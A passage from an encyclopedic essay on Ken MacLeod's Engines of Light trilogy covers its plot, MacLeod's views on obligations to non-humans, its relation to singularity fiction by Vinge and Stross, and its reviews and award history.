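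Matt distrusts every collective larger than a neighbourhood, but he may have changed by this point. A LibraryThing reader noticed that from *Dark Light* onwards MacLeod writes in the present tense whenever Matt is in a scene. This stops at the end of the fifth chapter of *Engine City*, when the Multipliers offer to take him into their society, an offer he turns out to have accepted. The reader suggests that the Multipliers' shared mind has been telling the rest of the story all along. The evidence is thin, since the reader admits that other characters join them without any such change in the narration.

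New Babylon responds with the nuclear weapons. The Multipliers get through anyway, with help from the Bright Star Cultures, and bring agelessness and an end to scarcity. The novel's epigraph comes from Gerrard Winstanley, whose followers, the Diggers, farmed common land in Surrey in 1649. Winstanley accused "kingly" government of ruling the earth "by that cheating art of buying and selling". The Multipliers do away with most buying and selling, without the party or the five-year plans that Volkov thought necessary.

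The saurs and krakens panic and disappear, taking with them the arbitration and hospitals the old republic relied on. Someone drops a nuclear weapon on New Babylon. The blog reviewer could not work out whether Volkov or the gods were responsible, and compared the book to a firework that breaks into thousands of pieces for the reader to pick up. Olson likewise found the characters' motives "too murky". Publishers Weekly was more positive, finding the political debates "as engaging as always".

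### The killing of a god

Near the end, the heroes kill a god because some of the gods might attack, though perhaps not this one. A LibraryThing reader found the act baffling, and asked what it achieved and why they chose this god, "besides convenience". If the god had done nothing, there is no good answer to the second question. The same reasoning was behind Volkov's defences and the European faction's wish to strike America first. Matt's friends and descendants opposed pre-emption in both cases, so it is disturbing to see their side adopt it.

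In the novels, killing a god is theicide, the ultimate crime. Every god is a multitude of thinking individuals, so killing one is closer to exterminating a people than to murdering a person. It is also extremely dangerous, because the dead god's neighbours can steer asteroids.

Matt and his saur friend Salasso die together in what Mendlesohn calls "a blaze of glory". They return joined with Volkov in one new being. It remembers flying a skiff over endless forests with four-fingered hands, as Salasso did. It also remembers Matt staggering through a city under fireworks, and the red-hot surface that Volkov saw on Venus. It is surprised that anyone so small should have such memories. It is presumably a young Multiplier, since they inherit memories. Mendlesohn counts Volkov among those whom Matt loved, reasoning that a beloved enemy is as much a true love as a beloved friend.

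The trilogy ends with the sentence "Overhead quietly, without any fuss, the starships were coming in." It adapts the end of Arthur C. Clarke's story "The Nine Billion Names of God" (1953), in which the stars go out because monks have finished listing God's names and the universe has served its purpose. In MacLeod's version, starships keep travelling after a god has died.

### What humans owe to other species

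In October 2000, just after *Cosmonaut Keep* appeared in Britain, MacLeod told Locus that "we have no obligations towards non-human entities of any kind whatsoever". He was defending Ellen May Ngwethu, the heroine of his earlier novel *The Cassini Division*, who is willing to wipe out whole non-human races. He argued that morality is sympathy, which Scottish philosophers such as David Hume and Adam Smith called moral sentiment. Sympathy requires the parties to have something in common, such as certain emotional capacities, and nothing guarantees that it extends beyond the human species. In his view, humans can therefore deal with aliens in a purely practical way.

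The argument does not fully support the conclusion. If morality depends on shared feelings, a non-human who shares them has a claim on us, and whether any do is a question of fact. The trilogy has many such beings. Salasso works beside humans, smokes pot and dies with his closest human friend. In *Engine City*, Gregor and Elizabeth meet selkies, another species from Earth, and manage to communicate with them without a common language. Even the Multipliers, who share no ancestry with humans, turn out to be good company. The novels support MacLeod's account of sympathy but show it extending to non-humans, though he expected it to stop at humans.

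The gods are harder to judge, because the ban on killing them could be entirely practical. They can drop an asteroid on a city, so people have reason to leave them alone even without sympathy for them. Theicide may be a crime only because the gods are strong enough to make it one. This would fit another of MacLeod's convictions from the same period, which he recalls in his 2015 essay. He had been reading Dora Marsden, an English feminist editor who wrote in 1914 that every living thing claims its place and keeps it only as long as stronger ones permit. From her he took the idea that "a realistic socialism rests not on morals but on might".

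Fear does not explain readers' response to the first god's death, though. The LibraryThing reader who complained about the killing in *Engine City* also called the god's death in *Dark Light* a tragedy, recalling that the god had seemed to have nothing against humans.

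## How was the trilogy received, and how does it relate to singularity fiction?

Before the trilogy, MacLeod wrote books in which people destroy superhuman minds that people had made. The main threat in the four Fall Revolution novels (1995–1999) comes from the fast folk, posthumans who live at Jupiter.

### The fast folk and the Extropians

The fast folk descend from the Outwarders, people who left for the outer solar system and turned themselves into minds running on computers. Such minds could run much faster than a brain. At a thousand times human speed, one would do a thousand years of thinking in a single year, leaving ordinary people little time to react to its decisions. In *The Cassini Division* (1998), computer viruses broadcast from Jupiter have made electronic computers unsafe throughout the inner solar system. The Division is the elite force of a classless society called the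 Solar Union. The novel's heroine, Ellen May Ngwethu, and her comrades remove the threat by crashing comets into Jupiter.

MacLeod told Winter that he modelled the Outwarders on the Extropians, a real movement that began in California in the late 1980s. Extropians hoped that technology would abolish ageing and death and lift the limits on human intelligence. According to MacLeod, some of them were "quite blatant" about wanting to become posthumans with godlike power who would not care at all about humanity. If such beings ever existed, he said, humanity should "do unto them before they do unto us".

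Winter had told MacLeod that some critics think the novel excuses or even glamorizes genocide. MacLeod called the word "genocide" unhelpful and compared Ellen's attack to the total war waged by General Sherman in the American Civil War and "Bomber" Harris in the Second World War. The comparison is weak because Sherman and Harris wanted the enemy to surrender, and most of the enemy population survived both wars, while Ellen's plan leaves nobody to surrender.

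His better argument is that if a mind can outthink everyone and does not care whether they live, waiting for proof that it is hostile may mean waiting too long. But this argument requires knowing beforehand what posthumans would want, and the remarks of some Extropians are poor evidence of that because the Extropians were still human when they made them.

### "Rapture for nerds"

Ellen also mocks the Outwarders with the phrase "rapture for nerds", which became a common joke about the singularity. In some forms of evangelical Christianity, the Rapture is the moment when Christ will lift believers bodily into heaven and leave everyone else behind. In the nerds' version, believers escape death by copying their minds into computers.

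People often credit MacLeod with inventing the phrase, but Charlie Stross reports that MacLeod says he got it from somewhere else. Stross said this in The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion of the two writers' novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. One participant had remembered Ellen using roughly those words, and another had quoted a newspaper article that credited MacLeod. Stross could not remember what MacLeod's source was.

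Stross and Doctorow were gentler about the idea than Ellen is. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and thought uploading everyone to "AI heaven" would be "kind of cool". Doctorow described the book as ambivalent rather than contemptuous. The Center for the Study of Science Fiction's *John W. Campbell Memorial Award Finalists* lists both the book and MacLeod's novel *Intrusion* as 2013 finalists for the award, a juried prize for the best science fiction novel of the year.

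MacLeod has since included himself among the science fiction writers of the 1990s who expected too much of AI. In an interview with Huawei, the Chinese technology company, before the 2024 World Science Fiction Convention in Glasgow, he said that these writers "really bought into the hype about AI", did the same with nanotechnology, and oversold what both could do in the near future. Asked whether AI excited him or whether he would wait and see, he answered "a bit of both". AI has advanced a great deal since the interview, but he was criticizing the timetable in 1990s fiction and did not say that such minds were impossible.

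### What changes when nobody built the gods

The American reviewer Rich Horton noticed the change of direction as soon as *Cosmonaut Keep* appeared. In a piece from 2000, reposted in *Birthday Review* (Horton, 2018), he remarked that each of MacLeod's first four novels contains "what could be called a genocide of AI's". He had enjoyed those books but thought MacLeod was reusing the same material, and he was pleased to find several species of aliens in place of the AIs.

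MacLeod's own account is similar. In the Culture, the utopia of Banks's novels, machines called Minds run nearly everything and smaller machines called drones live among the people. MacLeod told Winter that he gave their places to the giant squid and the little grey aliens. Some AIs remain in the Edinburgh chapters, but as office staff rather than rivals to humanity. Horton mentions that the programmers Matt manages are either AIs or ageing humans who remember old code.

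The gods are as far above humans as the fast folk are, but they did not arise through a singularity. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, gave the idea of a singularity its best-known form in a 1993 essay. Once people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it can design a better one, which can design a better one still. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each successor takes half as long as the one before. The endless series then fits into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4. Physical limits would stop any real series much sooner, but this acceleration is why so many singularity stories depend on a short period, the take-off, in which humans can still do something.

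The gods had no take-off that humans could have prevented. Natural selection produced them from bacteria, and 65 million years ago they could already steer an asteroid onto a city. No laboratory, and no movement like the Outwarders, chose to create them, so nobody is to blame for their existence.

The gods' age and numbers also undermine the case for striking first. The Cassini Division can hope to win because its enemies all live in one place and humans control the comets. In the trilogy, the gods live in the comets and asteroids around every star, and they have attacked their neighbours by dropping a rock on them. People kill one god near the end, but billions remain.

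A singularity may still have happened on Earth. Horton includes the question of what became of Earth after the Bright Star left among the novel's frightening implications. Nobody can answer it, because nothing in the trilogy travels faster than light. The crew left in 2049, and *Dark Light* takes place a little over two centuries after they arrived. If machines had overtaken humanity in 2300, the news would not have reached them yet. Vinge used a similar gap in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters pass the crucial years in suspended time and wake to an empty Earth. They spend much of the novel wondering what happened, whereas MacLeod's characters are busy with the planets they are on.

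In *Engine City*, the Multipliers bring agelessness, plenty and shared memories, which is much of what the Extropians wanted. The changes come from friendly, furry aliens with an ancient biology of their own, and the people who accept them go on arguing about politics much as before. Those two facts distinguish the result from a singularity, though someone who read only those chapters might well call it one.

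### Stross's singularity and MacLeod's return to it

Stross, a friend of MacLeod's, was meanwhile writing about the singularity directly. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles* calls his *Accelerando* (2005) the fullest attempt yet in science fiction to show what a singularity would do to human life. The novel follows three generations of one family as machine minds surpass their makers and take apart the inner planets to build more computers, and the remaining humans move out to Saturn. Stross's posthumans treat planets as raw material, just as humans in MacLeod's trilogy had hoped to treat the asteroids.

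The book that most resembles the trilogy is Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), a space opera watched over by a vast AI called the Eschaton. The Eschaton has moved most of humanity from Earth to planets around other stars. It has also issued a commandment against any use of time travel that might interfere with its past. It tells people plainly that it is not their god and that it is descended from them.

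The Eschaton has to protect human history because that history produced it. MacLeod's gods owe humans nothing and would lose nothing if humans had never evolved, so their only commandment is to keep quiet. They left the work of moving people to the saurs and krakens.

The trilogy was a temporary break from MacLeod's writing about AI. His next novel, *Newton's Wake* (2004), is set after the Hard Rapture, when military AIs became superhuman in the middle of a war. Most of these minds have moved on, and the surviving humans fight over the machinery they left. A Glasgow crime family controls the wormhole network that links the planets. MacLeod wrote about machine minds again in *The Corporation Wars* (2016–2017), in which robots become conscious.

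### Prizes

*Cosmonaut Keep* came out in Britain in 2000 and in the United States in 2001, so it competed for two major prizes in different years. The first was the Arthur C. Clarke Award, which a jury gives to a science fiction novel published in Britain. Locus' *China Miéville wins Arthur C. Clarke Award* (2001) reported that the novel was shortlisted but lost to Miéville's *Perdido Street Station*.

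The second was the Hugo, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on. The Hugo Awards' *2002 Hugo Nominating and Voting Statistics* (2002) show that 44 of the 486 people who nominated novels chose *Cosmonaut Keep*. It tied with Robert Charles Wilson's *The Chronoliths* for the last two places on the ballot, eleven nominations ahead of the nearest rivals. Neil Gaiman's *American Gods* won. *Cosmonaut Keep* was the first choice on 55 of 794 ballots and finished last of the six nominees, losing fifth place to *The Chronoliths* by 298 votes to 250.

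Singularity fiction did well on the same ballot. Vinge won best novella, and "Lobsters", the story that became the opening of *Accelerando*, came fourth of five novelettes.

*Dark Light* was a finalist for the Campbell Memorial Award (Locus, 2002). One publisher's blurb also wrongly calls it a Hugo finalist. The Hugo Awards' *2002 Hugo Awards* does not list it among the finalists, and the Science Fiction Awards Database, run by Locus, credits MacLeod with four Hugo nominations, none for *Dark Light*.

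| Novel | Juried shortlists | Hugo for best novel | Place in the Locus readers' poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cosmonaut Keep* | Clarke, 2001 | finalist, 2002 | 6th |
| *Dark Light* | Campbell Memorial, 2002; Tiptree, 2001 | none | 17th |
| *Engine City* | none | none | 14th |

*Dark Light* was shortlisted for the James Tiptree Jr. Award, now called the Otherwise Award, which goes to fiction that explores gender. It made the list because of the sky people, whose work determines whether they count as men or women. In the judges' comments in the award's *2001 Honor List*, the novelist Suzy McKee Charnas did not think the book was really about gender, but was delighted to see the subject "lightly folded into the mix". She thought MacLeod might have treated it too lightly, since he does not explain what a society gains by tying gender to indoor or outdoor work.

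Peter Halasz, another judge, liked the lack of explanation. He felt "whiplash" when a character was "he" on one page and "she" on the next, but this made him work out the system for himself. Charnas's question is fair, and Halasz had no answer to it either. Months later he was still wondering how such a society could have developed.

### From a warm welcome to a disappointing end

Reviewers liked the first book best. Horton thought it one of the best novels he had read in 2000, and Publishers Weekly wrote that a book rarely demands so much of the reader and then delivers. Horton thought the love stories were resolved too conveniently, while Publishers Weekly found them false. Its reviewer was also sometimes confused by the politics.

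The book does demand a lot of its readers. Horton warned that the prologue makes sense only at the end. Jo Walton, in *Unravelling the universe*, recommended the novel as an introduction to MacLeod, but not to science fiction, because he expects readers to assemble the background from hints. She enjoyed doing so, and found the book much more lighthearted than the Fall Revolution. One commenter on her article thought it rang hollow and remembered *The Cassini Division* far more clearly.

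*Dark Light* had a cooler reception. Publishers Weekly called it "worthy" but ranked the first two books of the trilogy a little below the Fall Revolution, and advised readers not to start with the second. Olson found the story entertaining but thought it "doesn't really go anywhere".

He had the same complaint about *Engine City*, but his bigger one was that it settled nothing about the gods, krakens, grey aliens and several kinds of hominid introduced in the first book. He wondered whether a fourth book was coming, though he doubted it. Even so, he found the novel fun to read because MacLeod is so inventive. Publishers Weekly was more satisfied and expected the book to please those who already liked the series. Locus readers ranked it slightly above *Dark Light*, though against a different year's novels, and Locus' *2002 Recommended Reading List* (2003) included it.

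A 2003 review on the website Cloggie said that MacLeod seemed to have grown bored and crammed everything that needed resolving into one slim book. This was close to the reason he later gave for the abrupt ending. Eleven years after the review, MacLeod told Winter that he had been embarrassed by a premise that had come to seem ridiculous. He brought the series to "as sombre and final a halt as I could manage" and then, he joked, "claimed I had committed trilogy".

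This also helps to explain the loose ends Olson noted, because MacLeod could leave the hominids and squid for later books. He has not returned to the series. When he spoke to the Plutopia podcast in early 2026, he had two or three chapters left to write of his twenty-first novel.

The premise embarrassed MacLeod more than it did his reviewers. The Cloggie reviewer admired his attempt to make one coherent story out of flying saucers, abductions, space squid and alien gods, and called it "Fortean space opera". Charles Fort was an American who collected reports of strange events, such as falls of frogs, and suggested that humans might be somebody's property. The reviewer thought MacLeod "nearly succeeded" in building a story and a worldview on that idea, and that the main fault was haste, which a longer third book might have fixed.

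The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction has a different explanation, which doesn't depend on MacLeod losing faith in the squid. It argues that he opens debates that are hard to close, although a story has to end, and its main example is a later novel, *The Execution Channel*. *Engine City* also fits this description. Volkov and Matt disagree about how people should change a society, and both men can die without the plot showing which of them was right.

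### The trilogy among space operas

Winter called the trilogy a touchstone of New Space Opera, the largely British revival of large-scale space adventure that began around 1990. MacLeod's critical standing was already well established when Winter wrote. In 2003, the year after *Engine City*, the Science Fiction Foundation had published *The True Knowledge of Ken MacLeod*, a collection of essays on his work edited by Andrew M. Butler and Farah Mendlesohn.

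MacLeod told Winter that he was never much taken with the space operas of pulp writers such as E. E. "Doc" Smith. He and Banks preferred Charles L. Harness's *The Paradox Men*, which they read in a 1967 paperback whose introduction called it "Widescreen Baroque", and both hoped to write something that deserved the name. Another early favourite was M. John Harrison's *The Centauri Device* (1974). Harrison wrote it as an attack on space opera from within, which MacLeod missed completely.

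The trilogy reminded Horton of an older American writer, Poul Anderson. He compared the merchants who visit Mingulay to Anderson's Kith, starship crews who age slowly while centuries pass on the planets they trade with. He saw the same kind of people in Robert Heinlein's *Citizen of the Galaxy* and in Vinge's Qeng Ho. MacLeod's traders, however, are only passengers, because the krakens decide where the ships go.

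In the 2012 discussion, Stross distinguished traditional science fiction readers, who want stories in which "things go faster", from an internet-minded audience that wants stories in which "things get smarter". The trilogy has much for the first group, though its ships cannot travel faster than light. It also has minds that became smarter long ago without human help, which may suit the second group.

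Stross also listed what he saw as the unspoken beliefs of traditional science fiction, including that unexplored territory is there for the taking and that humans are the summit of creation. He was not discussing MacLeod, but the trilogy contradicts both beliefs, because the asteroids already have inhabitants and humans reach the Second Sphere as cargo.
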